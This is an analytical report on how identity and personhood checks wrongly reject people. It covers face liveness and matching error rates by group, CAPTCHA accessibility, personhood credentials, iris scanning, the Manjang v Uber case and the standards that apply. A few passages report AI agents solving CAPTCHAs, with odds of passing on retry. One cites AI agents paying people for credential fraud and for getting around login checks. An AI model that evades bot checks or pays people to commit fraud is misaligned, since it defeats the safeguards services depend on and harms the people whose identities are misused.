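After the liveness check, the software compares pictures from two moments in the session to make sure the same person is still there. One man failed this step. Staff helped him and concluded that his device was probably the cause, but a member of the public at home would not have had that help.

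Even a perfect zero has limits. If a check rejects a share *p* of people, the chance that it accepts all *n* people in a test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has a 5 percent chance of producing no rejections is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For all but very small tests, this is close to 3 divided by *n*. Applied to the New Zealand volunteers, with group sizes worked out from BixeLab's percentages, it gives:

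| People tested, with no rejections | Highest plausible rejection rate |
|---|---|
| 148 (all volunteers) | 2.0% |
| 41 (Māori) | 7.0% |
| 30 (for comparison) | 9.5% |
| 16 (Pasifika) | 17% |
| 2 (the most who can have been over 70) | 78% |

The test rules out a very high rate of wrongful rejection for Māori users in general, provided they can retry, but it provides almost no evidence about people over 70. None of the volunteers had tā moko, the traditional Māori facial tattoo, although the test plan recommended that 10 to 30 percent of them should. BixeLab notes that the test included fewer than the 245 people specified for measuring matching accuracy at 95 percent confidence. Government employees may also be more used to online forms than the public is.

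BixeLab found that liveness scores ranged more widely for Māori volunteers than for the non-Māori, non-Pasifika group. There was no gap in rejections at the current threshold, but a stricter one might reject more Māori people.

The step that compares the selfie with the passport photo wrongly rejected 2 of 220 genuine pairs, or 0.9 percent. It also wrongly accepted 123 of 140,140 pairs of different people, about one in 1,100, and did so more often for Māori and Pasifika faces. BixeLab's summary reports no significant disparities between ethnic groups in matching, but its test found an overwhelming association between ethnicity and false matches. The summary seems to cover only whether genuine users get in. The association is somewhat less certain than the test implies, because each selfie appears in 637 comparisons and the department blamed some of the false matches on poor pictures.

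### How many people an audit needs

To compare groups, auditors need far more volunteers than New Zealand had. If a complete check rejects 10.5 percent of people overall and 13.1 percent of one group, a rate 25 percent higher, an auditor needs about 1,100 people from that group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level. GSA had 576 people in its darkest skin group.

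Face matching errors are much rarer, so measuring them requires much larger samples. If a matcher fails for 0.2 percent of people overall and 0.25 percent of one group, an auditor needs about 67,000 people from that group to detect the difference. No laboratory could invite that many people to take selfies, so researchers who study matching by group use large collections of stored photographs, from which they learn nothing about phones, documents or liveness.

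### False non-matches in NIST's tests

NIST runs the main tests of this kind and updates them as companies submit new algorithms. Its *FRTE Demographics* reports false non-matches and false matches separately and gives different causes for each.

False non-matches depend heavily on photo quality. A camera may underexpose a dark face or overexpose a pale one, and a camera at a fixed height may photograph very tall or short people at a bad angle. NIST measures false non-matches by comparing photos from airport immigration desks with good portraits, so its results include the effects of some bad photography. But we can't use them to predict how often selfies taken at home on a phone will fail to match.

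Age matters too, especially when the document photo is old. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, includes results for a 2024 Clearview AI algorithm that searched for people in a database of 1.6 million. When the stored picture showed a young teenager and the new one was taken ten years later, the algorithm missed 15.5 percent of women and 22.3 percent of men. It did best with people aged 30 to 60, and some other algorithms did much better with teenagers. Searching a database is harder than comparing a face with one passport photo, and many documents expire in less than ten years, so these rates are more a warning about old photos than an estimate of rejections.

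Grother lists injuries among the remaining causes of error, along with very poor pictures, long-term ageing and childhood. This gives some support to the people with facial differences who reported trouble with banking apps, though the talk includes no error rate for them.

### False matches, and how they can exclude people

In 2019 NIST found higher false match rates among women, East Asian and African people, and the oldest and youngest. The gaps varied greatly in size between algorithms. According to Grother, most algorithms submitted since then still have false match rates that vary by demographic group.

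Grother reports results for one algorithm from 2023, set at a threshold that should produce 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons. It wrongly matched about one pair in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 among Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. These errors occur even with excellent photographs, so better lighting won't remove them. Training photographs may explain part of the gap, since some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces.

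In a selfie-and-passport check, a thief could use a 70-year-old Nigerian woman's stolen passport with a much better chance of success if the thief shared her age, sex and origin. This doesn't cause the woman herself to be refused. In the first round of the DHS tests, impostors who resembled their victims in these ways were about ten times as likely to match as random impostors. In the second round, they were 11 times as likely to match on the median system.

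False matches exclude people in searches for duplicate accounts. Grother gives an example in which people can falsely match only members of their own group. One group has 20,000 registered people and a false match rate of one in 100,000, while the other has 80,000 people and a rate of one in 10 million. A newcomer from the smaller group has nearly a 20 percent chance of matching somebody already registered, compared with 0.8 percent for a newcomer from the larger group. Similar gaps appear in real tests. In one set of searches that Grother presents, false matches occurred for about one in 16 East Asian women and one in 1,300 Eastern European men.

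Twins of any ethnicity face the same risk, because face matchers often give them a high similarity score. By Grother's figures, about 0.7 percent of Americans are identical twins. If one twin has already registered, a duplicate search may cause the other to be rejected, and retaking the selfie in better light is unlikely to help.

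## Personhood credentials, iris scans and the puzzle tests they replace

Many websites need to know only whether a visitor is a person, not who the person is. For about two decades they have mostly relied on CAPTCHAs, puzzles that ask visitors to copy distorted letters, pick out pictures or drag a piece into place. These work only while most people can solve them and most programs can't. AI now solves many of them, so some researchers and companies want to replace them with personhood credentials. A credential doesn't test people's eyesight or reactions at every visit, but someone has to issue it first, and each way of issuing one leaves some people out.

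### What AI can solve

*Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) found that people solved 93.3 percent of puzzles across 20 modern types, far more than any AI agent. In *HLL*, Song, Su and colleagues (2026) tested eight agents on ten types of puzzle. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 62 percent of harder versions.

In another test, the agents also had to produce a believable series of clicks and drags. On the same eight types of puzzle, Claude's score fell from 88 to 24 percent, and the best agent, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 45 percent. This gives little protection, because a program can try again. If its attempts are independent, a program with a 45 percent chance of success has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once in three tries. Newer models would probably do better.

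Websites that judge pointer movements as well as answers may reject more people. Someone using a keyboard, a switch or an eye tracker may make the pointer jump straight to its target, much as a program does. Song and colleagues tested AI agents, so their scores don't measure how often people using these devices would fail.

Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, notes that sites most often give puzzles to visitors who share a network address, above all users of Tor, a network that hides addresses. Owners of Apple devices can skip some puzzles because Apple vouches that the device is genuine. By 2010, attackers could get around the puzzles by paying people as little as a dollar per thousand to solve them.

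### Puzzles for people who can't see them

A screen reader, which reads web pages aloud, can't read the distorted letters in a CAPTCHA, because bots could also read any text that it could. In a 2023–24 survey by WebAIM, a web accessibility organisation, screen reader users ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic thing they met online, according to Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025). CAPTCHAs had held roughly that position for over a decade.

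Some sites offer an audio puzzle instead, in which the user types the digits or words they hear. The largest comparison of blind and sighted people, Bigham and Cavender's *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use*, dates from 2009. According to a summary of the study, 89 blind participants solved 43 percent of audio puzzles on the first try, taking 51 seconds on average. Sighted participants solved 39 percent of the audio puzzles, but nearly 80 percent of visual ones, in about 10 seconds each.

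Blind people solved audio puzzles about as often as sighted people, but they took more than twice as long. They also had no easier puzzle to switch to. Part of the trouble was the web page, since a redesigned page with the same recordings raised blind participants' first-try success to 68.5 percent. *Gotta CAPTCHA 'Em All* (2021) describes a much smaller study in which six blind people completed 46 percent of tasks on an early version of Google's audio test.

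AI can now solve many audio puzzles. In *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models*, Ding, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave 30 examples of each of seven audio tests to several AI systems and to 63 people, 36 of whom had visual impairments.

| Audio test | Solved by AI, depending on the system | Puzzles that all three human testers solved at the first try |
|---|---|---|
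| Geetest | 93–100% | 100% |
| Google | 70–97% | 23% |
| Character | 17–97% | 50% |
| Math | 0–63% | 80% |
| MTCaptcha | 10–47% | 80% |
| Arkose Labs | 3–47% | 77% |
| Telephone | 3–30% | 23% |

The last column makes the tests look harder than they would be for one user, because three people tried each puzzle and Ding and colleagues counted only the slowest. If the three results were independent, Google's 23 percent corresponds to about 62 percent for a single person (0.616³ = 0.23). Every AI system still did better than that on Google's test. The results tables don't separate blind from sighted people, so they don't show whether blind people did worse.

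The Math and Character tests come from *Blind and Human*, in which Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues designed four audio puzzles that they hoped people with visual impairments would solve faster and more accurately. In the Character test, the listener counts how often a digit occurs. Some of the AI systems solved this test more than 90 percent of the time, so it now does little to stop bots.

Ding and colleagues propose a new test that turns speech into a few whistling tones, which people can understand once they have heard the original clip. All the human testers passed on the first try, and the AI systems never did. But users choose from a small set of clips, so guessing alone should have solved a few of the 300 AI attempts. The systems may often have failed to give a usable answer, which an attacker could fix. An attacker could also train a system on these sounds, which the researchers didn't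 try.

People with partial sight have trouble with ordinary puzzles too. *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) describes a small study of Google's reCAPTCHA in which 30 people with ordinary sight passed 82.5 percent of attempts. Another 20 people with poor sight passed 70.6 percent with their glasses on and 48.4 percent without them. If attempts were independent, a site that locked users out after three failures would exclude 0.5 percent of the first group, and 2.5 percent of the second with glasses or 14 percent without. The researchers were promoting a rival test that uses a thermal camera, so they had an interest in reCAPTCHA doing badly.

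### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, argue for replacing tests of behaviour with these anonymous credentials. The idea relies on two things AI can't do, which are to pass as a person offline and to break modern cryptography. In one version, it works like this:

1. A woman goes to an issuer, such as a government office. The issuer checks that she is a real person and that it hasn't given her a credential before.
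2. Her phone creates a pair of linked numbers. The private key stays on the phone, and the issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys.
3. Later, a forum asks for proof that she is a person. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that she holds the private key to some entry on the list without revealing which entry.
4. The phone also sends a code, called a nullifier, which it computes from her private key and the forum's identity. She gets the same code each time she visits this forum, so she can't open a second account there. Every other site gets a different code, so sites can't combine their records of her.
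5. After a set period the credential expires, or the issuer checks that she still holds it.

The forum can also ban a code, which stops the person behind it from coming back under a new name. This helps against trolls, but someone a moderator bans by mistake can't start again either.

A shared credential concentrates false rejections on fewer people. Suppose everyone wants to use ten services. If each service runs its own check and wrongly rejects 5 percent of people at random, about 40 percent of people lose at least one service, but almost nobody loses all ten. If all ten rely on one issuer with the same error rate, 5 percent of people lose all ten and the rest lose none. The average loss is half a service per person in both cases, but losing all ten is much worse than having to find an alternative to one.

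Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers so that people can choose the kind of check they prefer. They also suggest that services would exclude fewer people if they required credentials only for extra features. But each issuer a site adds to include more people also weakens its limit on accounts, because someone who qualifies with three issuers can open three accounts on a site that accepts all of them.

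Privacy protections make a lost credential harder to replace. An issuer can record that somebody used a particular tax number without recording which credential that person received. If someone then loses her phone, the issuer doesn't know which key to cancel, and giving her a new one would break the limit of one credential per person. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes, or short expiry dates to reduce the wait. Someone who loses a one-month credential on a random day waits about two weeks on average, compared with six months for a one-year credential. But people with one-month credentials have to enrol 12 times a year. If each enrolment wrongly refuses 2 percent of people at random, about 22 percent will be refused at least once a year.

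### Issuing credentials from government documents

The simplest way to limit each person to one credential is to base it on something already limited to one per person, such as a birth certificate or tax number. This excludes people without one. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to figures that Adler and colleagues cite. Refugees may have particular trouble getting or keeping a credential. About 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity usable for online transactions, so an issuer that works only online could exclude many more.

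People with documents can fail too. An issuer that checks a passport and a selfie remotely makes the same errors as a bank that uses the same check, and even the best vendor in the US government's study of complete checks rejected one genuine person in ten. Adler and colleagues also want credentials to survive changes in a person's circumstances, such as a new citizenship. They point out that an American who changes their name must contact many government agencies, and an issuer could be one more organization to contact.

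One of the newer proposals, by Porcelli, would use the European Union's digital identity wallet, an app that every member state must provide free of charge. The wallet shows the user's identity data to one issuer, which signs a limited number of tokens without seeing them. The browser uses up a token at each site, and the token shows only that a person vouches for the visitor. This spares people a new enrolment, but Porcelli acknowledges that the proposal excludes people from outside the EU and anyone without a suitable device.

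The token limit doesn't yet hold per person either, because the current wallet design lets a user have several pseudonyms with the same issuer, and each pseudonym gets its own tokens.

Governments could also exclude people on purpose. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government might deny credentials to dissidents. In Porcelli's scheme, a state can stop someone's supply of tokens by revoking their identity data, though tokens the person already holds keep working until they expire.

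### Issuing credentials from iris scans

World, a company project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, verifies people without documents. Its spherical scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they are human and haven't registered before, and World then issues them a World ID (Torpey, 2026, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*). By World's own count, about 18 million people have verified (cited in Porcelli). Biometrics could reach many people without papers, because nearly everyone has a body part that a scanner can measure.

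Applicants still have to get to an Orb, which is harder for people who live far from one or can't easily leave home. In October 2026 World launched a way for people on Zoom calls to prove they aren't deepfakes, and the company offers to place Orbs in client offices. Office Orbs make enrolment easy for employees of those firms but don't help a housebound freelancer who wants to join the same call.

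Certain eye conditions could also prevent a scan. Some people are born with little or no iris (aniridia), and others have lost an eye. Nystagmus, which makes the eyes move involuntarily, could blur the picture. These conditions give reason to expect some failures, but they don't establish how often the Orb fails.

People who pass an iris scan may also face a second biometric check when they use the credential. *BioBind* (2026) describes World's Face Auth, which compares faces on the user's phone, and a separate draft design that compares them on a protected cloud server. Face matching could therefore wrongly reject someone whose irises scanned without trouble.

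The law may also stop people from enrolling. Adler and colleagues note that by 2024 regulators in several places had investigated Worldcoin, now called World, and that some bans had already been overturned. Access may therefore depend on where people live and when they apply.

Other people will refuse to be scanned. Many privacy and civil liberties groups object to biometric systems, and it is hard to verify that a company's own scanner has no hidden way to leak data. Refusing is easy when the credential is only for a new social network, but much harder when an employer requires it for meetings. Torpey reports that some of the first financial firms to try World's Zoom product, or their crypto arms, had also bought World's cryptocurrency. Their interest is therefore weak evidence that ordinary employers or workers want the product.

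### When a newcomer matches a stranger

An issuer that searches for duplicates will also refuse some newcomers who falsely match a stranger, and this risk grows with the register. If N people have registered and each comparison has a probability f of producing a false match, a newcomer's chance of at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

The term 1 − f is the chance that one comparison correctly finds no match, and the newcomer needs all N comparisons to find no match. The formula assumes the comparisons are independent. The false match rates in this table are invented, and 18 million is World's count of verified people.

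| False match rate per comparison | 1 million registered | 18 million registered | 1 billion registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1.0% | 16% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 0.18% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.0001% | 0.0018% | 0.1% |

At a rate of one in 10 billion, the issuer would wrongly refuse about one newcomer in 550 once 18 million people have registered, and nearly one in ten once a billion have. The total number of people refused grows roughly with the square of the register's size, so it would reach about 16,000 by the time 18 million have registered and about 50 million by the time a billion have.

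The issuer can lower the false match rate by requiring a closer match before it decides that two scans come from the same person. But it will then miss more real duplicates, so more cheats will get a second credential. Retrying may help if a poor picture caused the false match, but not if the two irises produce similar codes.

Checking both eyes makes false matches much rarer. Suppose each eye has a false match rate of one in 100,000, the two eyes are independent, and the issuer counts a duplicate only when both match. The combined rate is then one in 10 billion. Someone with only one usable eye has no second comparison to rule out a false match, so among 18 million people they would falsely match about 180 on average. The issuer would almost certainly refuse them unless it had a separate procedure. An average rejection rate could easily hide this because so few people are affected.

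Irises likely have two advantages over faces in duplicate searches. Identical twins have different iris patterns, so a search should not confuse them as face matchers often do. The iris algorithm in Howard's tests also showed no effect of sex and race, unlike the face algorithms. But that was one algorithm, and such low error rates are hard to measure. Comparing 250,000 volunteers with one another gives about 31 billion pairs. At a rate of one in 10 billion, a tester would expect only three false matches, too few to compare men with women, let alone smaller groups.

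### Fake irises

An iris scanner also has to reject fakes. Fang and colleagues, whose tests of patterned contact lenses were discussed earlier, concluded that iris liveness detection protects women less well than men. This harm differs from exclusion because the software wrongly lets an attacker in.

Their results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Both neural networks accepted a larger share of women's fakes than men's, but one of them accepted 12 of 130 for women and 30 of 370 for men. At the men's rate, it would have accepted 10 or 11 of the women's fakes. The older texture method protected women better, accepting 8.5 percent of their fakes and 12.7 percent of men's, but it was also the method that wrongly rejected far more live women than men.

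Part of the networks' weakness with women's fakes may come from the dataset, which had 920 fakes from men for training and development and only 280 from women. The dataset's pictures came from two older commercial scanners, so the results don't show how well the Orb protects anyone.

In a one-per-person scheme, accepting a fake can also exclude a real person. If an attacker registers with a copy of a woman's iris, the scheme will refuse her as a duplicate when she arrives in person. The patterned lenses in Fang's test did not copy anyone's eyes, so they would be more useful to a cheat who wants a second credential.

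### Vouching by other members

With vouching, existing members confirm that a newcomer is real, so the newcomer needs no identity documents or scan. The first members are usually a small group whom the organisers have checked in some other way. BrightID and Proof of Humanity use social connections like this, according to *Personhood Credentials* (2025), a follow-up to Adler's paper.

People who know few members may never be able to join. Suppose a newcomer needs three members to vouch for them, and one in ten people is a member, spread evenly across the population. Someone with 50 contacts then has an 89 percent chance of knowing at least three members, compared with 7 percent for someone with 10 contacts. Real membership is likely to be clustered, which lowers the chances further for recent migrants, isolated older people and anyone whose friends haven't heard of the scheme.

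Requiring only one member to vouch would raise the chances of the person with 10 contacts to 65 percent. But it would let a single dishonest member admit any number of fake people, unless the scheme limited how often each member could vouch.

Vouching is also better at showing that a person exists than at showing they have only one account. Adler and colleagues point out that someone with several separate social circles could collect a credential from each. They suggest adding a biometric check, which would bring back some of the problems people chose vouching to avoid.

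Another scheme, Idena, required members to take a test at the same time to show that each was a separate human. Anyone who was ill, at work or unable to use the test then could presumably miss verification. The scheme also failed to keep accounts independent. Porcelli cites a study that found people renting out access to their accounts, and by May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40 percent of accounts.

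### Error rates by group

Adler and colleagues warn that the accuracy of biometric checks may differ between demographic groups, but they give no error rates for any way of issuing a credential. World's count of 18 million includes only people who passed, so it doesn't show who gets rejected either. A useful audit would count people who travelled to an Orb but couldn't give a usable scan, people wrongly refused as duplicates, and people who later failed a face check. It would break down each number by age, sex, skin tone and eye condition.

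Vouching would be harder to audit, because people who know no members may never apply and so never be counted as rejected. Researchers would have to invite a random sample of the public to join and see how many could find enough members to vouch for them.

The puzzle studies measure failures among people with poor sight, but most are small or old, and we can learn little from them about people with other disabilities. For iris liveness, the evidence is Fang's comparison of men and women. For credentials based on a remote selfie and document, the closest evidence is the US government study, which measured rejection rates by race, sex, age and skin tone but not by disability.

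### AI agents that act for people

A credential shows that a person enrolled, not that the same person is using the account now. Some proposals use this to let people openly have AI agents act for them.

In Adler and colleagues' version, a website accepts an agent that can prove it acts for a real person. If the agent causes harm and its owner does nothing, the website can suspend the owner's ability to verify agents. The credential doesn't reveal the owner's name, so a victim who wanted to sue would need some other way to identify the owner.

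Porcelli's scheme lets the agent spend its owner's tokens. The site can't distinguish the owner from the agent, but it can limit how much they read in total. If the owner has two one-hour sessions a day at 10 pages a minute, the agent can fetch at most 1,200 pages a day from that site. Other systems give the site more information. Web Bot Auth lets an agent sign its requests so that the site can identify the machine sending them. Another system extends existing login standards so that a person can authorise an agent and restrict what it does. World's new tools for banks also include agent verification, according to Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*.

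Personhood credentials could help people who need software to act for them. Someone who can't use a mouse could let an agent fill in a form without the agent having to imitate human clicks. Adler and colleagues give the hypothetical case of Bob, who lost his speech after a medical incident and now makes phone calls in an AI version of his own voice. Companies that filter out AI callers keep flagging him as a fraudster. A credential could let him prove that a real person is calling, if the company has a way to accept it and Bob was able to enrol.

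Per-person limits could still cause trouble for disabled people and carers. If Porcelli's scheme allowed one session per site per day, a disabled user who opened a site on her phone couldn't send an agent to it from her computer later that day. On a site that allows one account per credential, a carer who manages his own account and his mother's would need a credential for her too, even if she can't use a phone.

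Some services may not want agents at all. Adler and colleagues give the example of a dating site that bans members from delegating their conversations. Because the credential doesn't show who is typing, the site would have to look for signs of AI, such as activity at all hours. A person who has insomnia or writes with the help of software could easily show the same signs. A service that accepts credentials but bans agents could therefore end up judging behaviour again, as CAPTCHAs do.

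Proof that a person is behind an agent may also mean little if people sell it. Porcelli cites a study of a marketplace where AI agents offer human workers a median of $25 for tasks that include credential fraud and getting around login checks. Limiting each person to one credential makes such fraud more expensive to scale up, but doesn't show that the person who enrolled knows what the agent is doing.

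Even a voluntary credential could become hard to avoid. Adler and colleagues argue that owners of trustworthy agents will want to verify them, so people may come to suspect any agent without verification. That would give websites a useful signal, but it would also make a disabled person's agent look like a fraudster's if they rely on it but have no passport, no Orb nearby and nobody to vouch for them.

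## After a false rejection: alternatives, appeals and testing rules

The harm of a false rejection depends on what the person can do next. A traveller rejected by an automatic passport gate can usually go to an officer's desk and lose only a few minutes. In Face Equality International's survey of people with facial differences, 58 percent of those who had tried such gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never (Che, 2026, *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers*). Someone rejected by a banking app at home may have nobody to check their identity in person, and a courier rejected by a work app can lose their income.

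Two groups that are wrongly rejected at the same rate can therefore be excluded at different rates. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 10 percent of each group, and the only alternative is a visit to a post office. If 80 percent of the rejected people in one group make the trip and pass, compared with 40 percent in the other, the service excludes 2 percent of the first group and 6 percent of the second. The US government's study of complete checks didn't follow people after they were rejected, so it couldn't measure this difference.

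### The case of Pa Edrissa Manjang

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black man of African descent, began delivering for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire in November 2019. The next year Uber introduced a check that compared a courier's new selfie with their profile photo. Couriers needed access to the app to get work.

Uber described its selfie checks in its defence, which the 2022 judgment summarises (Employment Tribunals, *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*). Couriers could choose whether software or people reviewed the selfie. If they chose people, three reviewers looked at it, and at least two had to agree to fail it. If the software failed a courier, three people then reviewed the selfie. A selfie could fail because it didn't match the profile photo or because it seemed to be a photo of a photo, which is a liveness problem. Uber logged both as a "verification failure". After a second failure, it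 closed the account unless the courier won an appeal.

According to Uber, Manjang completed 43 checks between September 2020 and April 2021. He chose software for 36 of them and passed every time. He chose human reviewers for the other seven and failed once, on 1 December 2020. Uber asked him to register a substitute (another person to deliver on his account) and recorded a failure when he didn't. Many months later, staff looked at the December selfie again and decided it was dark but probably showed him.

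On 28 and 29 April 2021, Uber's systems flagged four attempts to log in to Manjang's account because the location and time suggested more than one person might be using it. According to the second judgment (Employment Tribunals, *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*, 2023), Uber later told the tribunal that its rule was to close an account after four such flags plus one past failure of the face check.

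Uber emailed Manjang on the evening of 30 April to say it was suspending him permanently for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, it wrote that he had failed the face check. He replied that the algorithm seemed to be racist and asked for a person to look at his photos. Support staff upheld the decision the next day, citing "continued mismatches".

Uber later admitted that it couldn't establish whether anyone had reviewed the case at that point. The support staff had no access to the face-check records and sent his complaint to a second support team instead of the appeals team. Uber restored the account on 16 September, 139 days after closing it, without sending him a message.

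Manjang brought a claim for indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation that autumn. Uber asked the tribunal to throw it out, arguing that its log showed no software failure. The judge refused in July 2022 and largely confirmed that decision after another hearing in September 2023. The tribunal had set aside 17 days for a full hearing in November 2024, but Manjang accepted a payment before then, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. The commission, which helped fund his case, says in its slides *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights* that Uber did not admit liability.

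### What the tribunal left undecided

No court ruled on whether the face check discriminated. BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* reports an allegation that the checks were "racially discriminatory". It also says that Microsoft, whose software Uber used, had admitted that its face recognition worked less well for ethnic minorities. This admission made the allegation plausible but doesn't show what happened to Manjang's photos. The judge called the decision to close his account automated, and left the role of face recognition in that decision to be settled at trial.

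If Uber's log is complete, it is fairly strong evidence that the software didn't cause the closure. Manjang disputed that it was complete, because the app had sometimes asked him to retake a selfie and the log left those attempts out. Uber's witness replied that the check hadn't worked in these cases and that they couldn't lead to a closure. Both could be right, in which case the log, like a BPCER, leaves out attempts without a usable picture and wouldn't show whether Black couriers had to retake more selfies.

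The case is better evidence of what can follow a false rejection. The mistake of December 2020 stayed on Manjang's record and contributed to the closure of his account five months later. When checks are frequent, a permanent mark is likely to affect many honest people. If an honest courier has a 1 percent chance of failing each check, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 43 checks is 35 percent. Couriers with a failure on record could then lose their work after a single burst of login flags. Uber could have let old failures expire, or looked at the photo again before relying on the failed check.

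Human review didn't protect Manjang, since human reviewers made the mistake. If three reviewers each wrongly fail 5 percent of genuine selfies, and their errors are independent, requiring two of them to agree lowers the rate to 0.7 percent. But reviewers looking at the same dark photo could easily make the same mistake. A new selfie in better light would have given them new information.

### Later cases in India and Australia

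A more recent case, this one about liveness checks, did produce a ruling. In April 2025, in the case of the acid attack survivor Pragya Prasun, India's Supreme Court told the country's central bank to make all the firms it regulates offer ways of proving liveness besides the "blinking of eyes", according to Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible*.

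The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) changed its rules that August. The new text reads: "The liveness check shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs." An official who rejects a customer must also record why. Recording reasons would have helped Manjang, who received two different explanations in one evening.

The Indian rule explicitly mentions liveness, and under it a rejected customer doesn't have to prove that other disabled people fail more often. But it is part of the rules on video calls run by trained staff, as a summary by the law firm Saraf and Partners (2025) shows. Prasun failed a check in a bank branch, so the rule may not cover cases like hers, although the court's order does.

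An appeal bench of the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, ordered Uber Eats to take back a driver in 2026, according to HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work*. The dispute seems to have been about an 85 percent threshold, not a face check. The bench held that the wording at issue called for "a judgment which would need to be made by a human actor". This driver had a union and a barrister, while two earlier drivers had lost similar cases without lawyers. Manjang also said he couldn't have challenged Uber without outside support, so a right of appeal may be of little use to a courier who has no union or lawyer.

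### Login.gov and the missing face match

A service can avoid false rejections by a face matcher if it verifies identity in other ways. For years Login.gov, the US government's sign-in service, checked people remotely without comparing their faces with their documents. Cruz Cain (2026) describes the steps in *Identity Verification*, testimony to Congress from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the federal audit agency. The user uploads pictures of both sides of a state identity card. A contractor checks that the card hasn't been tampered with and that the details belong to a single person. A service run by motor vehicle agencies verifies the licence data, and the contractor then confirms that the phone account is in the user's name.

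None of this shows that the person holding the phone is the person on the card. NIST's guidelines define three levels of assurance, and the second requires a service to verify this in person or remotely. Login.gov didn't meet this requirement until October 2024, according to GAO's *Identity Verification* (2025).

Partly for this reason, several agencies bought commercial services. Of the 24 large agencies that GAO surveyed, six used one alongside Login.gov and three used one instead. From fiscal year 2020 to 2023, agencies spent about $209 million on commercial services and $32.5 million on Login.gov. The tax authority used ID.me. In Oommen and Sharma's interviews, one blind person couldn't complete ID.me's face check without sighted help. So even though Login.gov left out face matching, some people were still given a face check by a commercial service.

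Login.gov finished testing identity checks at post offices in March 2024 and opened remote checks at the second level to all users a year later. By May 2025, its fraud team had found fraudulent accounts that had passed those checks too. GAO doesn't report how many accounts passed or how they did so. Its reports show that the earlier process fell short of the standard, but they don't show how much fraud a face match would have stopped.

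They also give no false rejection rate for the process without a face match. Nine agencies reported technical problems with Login.gov, including high failure rates. Even without a face check, a person can fail if their card won't scan or their phone account is in a partner's name.

### Comparing the alternatives

| Alternative | What it asks of the user | What it resists | Its weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
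| Visit in person | Travel, time and an accepted document | Injected video | Lookalikes and good forged documents |
| Video call with staff | A camera, a good connection and a shared language | Recordings, because staff can improvise | Face swaps in real time |
| Someone who vouches | A helper whom the service trusts | Attackers working alone | Dishonest or controlling helpers |
| Database and phone checks | Existing records and a phone in their own name | Invented people | Stolen personal data |

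An alternative helps only if it skips the step that caused the rejection. Login.gov users whose ID card won't upload can go to a post office, but they must first enter their Social Security number and phone number. Login.gov checks these details against databases before it issues the 30-day barcode that the post office needs. The visit therefore solves a camera problem but not a problem with a phone account, and it is little use to someone who can't leave home.

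A video call with staff suits people who can't follow an app's instructions. Staff can tell a blind customer to lift the phone, or ask someone who can't blink to turn their head. Deaf customers would need text or an interpreter. Staff time costs much more than software, so a service may offer few appointments. Staff may also be no better than software at spotting a good face swap, and a rule that lets them improvise helps only if they know what to look for.

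NIST's guidelines describe two kinds of helper. A trusted referee works for the service and can make a judgement when an applicant lacks the usual evidence. An applicant reference is someone outside the service, such as a carer or social worker, who vouches for the applicant. A reference could help someone with no passport or smartphone, but that person would then depend on somebody else, and an abusive relative could use the role to take over their account.

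Database checks require the least effort from the user, as long as the records exist. They presumably fail recent migrants and young adults more often, because these people have had less time to build records. They are also weak against thieves who have bought stolen data, and GAO has urged agencies to assume that people's identity information has already leaked.

If anyone can choose an alternative to the liveness check, attackers can too, and the service may be only as secure as the easier of the two. Requiring proof of disability first would protect the service but add an obstacle for the people the alternative is meant for. A bank could instead open the account and limit large transfers for the first few weeks, which would harm an honest customer much less than a refusal.

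### Which rules cover liveness

The standard for liveness testing, ISO/IEC 30107-3, defines how to count errors but sets no maximum for them. ISO/IEC 19795-10, from 2024, covers how to measure and report differences between demographic groups in biometric enrolment and recognition, but it also leaves the buyer to decide what difference is acceptable. A laboratory could apply the 2024 standard's methods to a liveness check, but a vendor that reports only its matching errors by group hasn't shown that its liveness check treats the groups alike.

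The 25 percent rule described earlier, from NIST's guidelines SP 800-63-4, covers only matching. A service could have a matcher that fails 0.2 percent of every group and a liveness check that rejects 3 percent of one group and 9 percent of another, and still meet that limit. The guidelines also require services to give applicants a way to complain and get problems fixed, and that requirement covers the whole process. The guidelines are written for US federal services, so private banks don't have to follow them.

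The FIDO Alliance, an industry body, certifies face checks and tests them for differences by age, sex and skin tone. iProov's product passed in 2024 with a laboratory false rejection rate of 0.14 percent, but the certificate gives no separate results for people with facial differences, Che reports. If one user in 1,000 had a condition that made the check fail every time, the overall rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

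Discrimination law is less precise but broader. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a rule that applies to everyone is indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group, and the claimant, at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". This test applies equally to liveness, matching and device checks because it is based on the rule's effect. Preventing fraud is clearly a legitimate aim, so a case would probably depend on whether the organisation could have prevented fraud with less harm.

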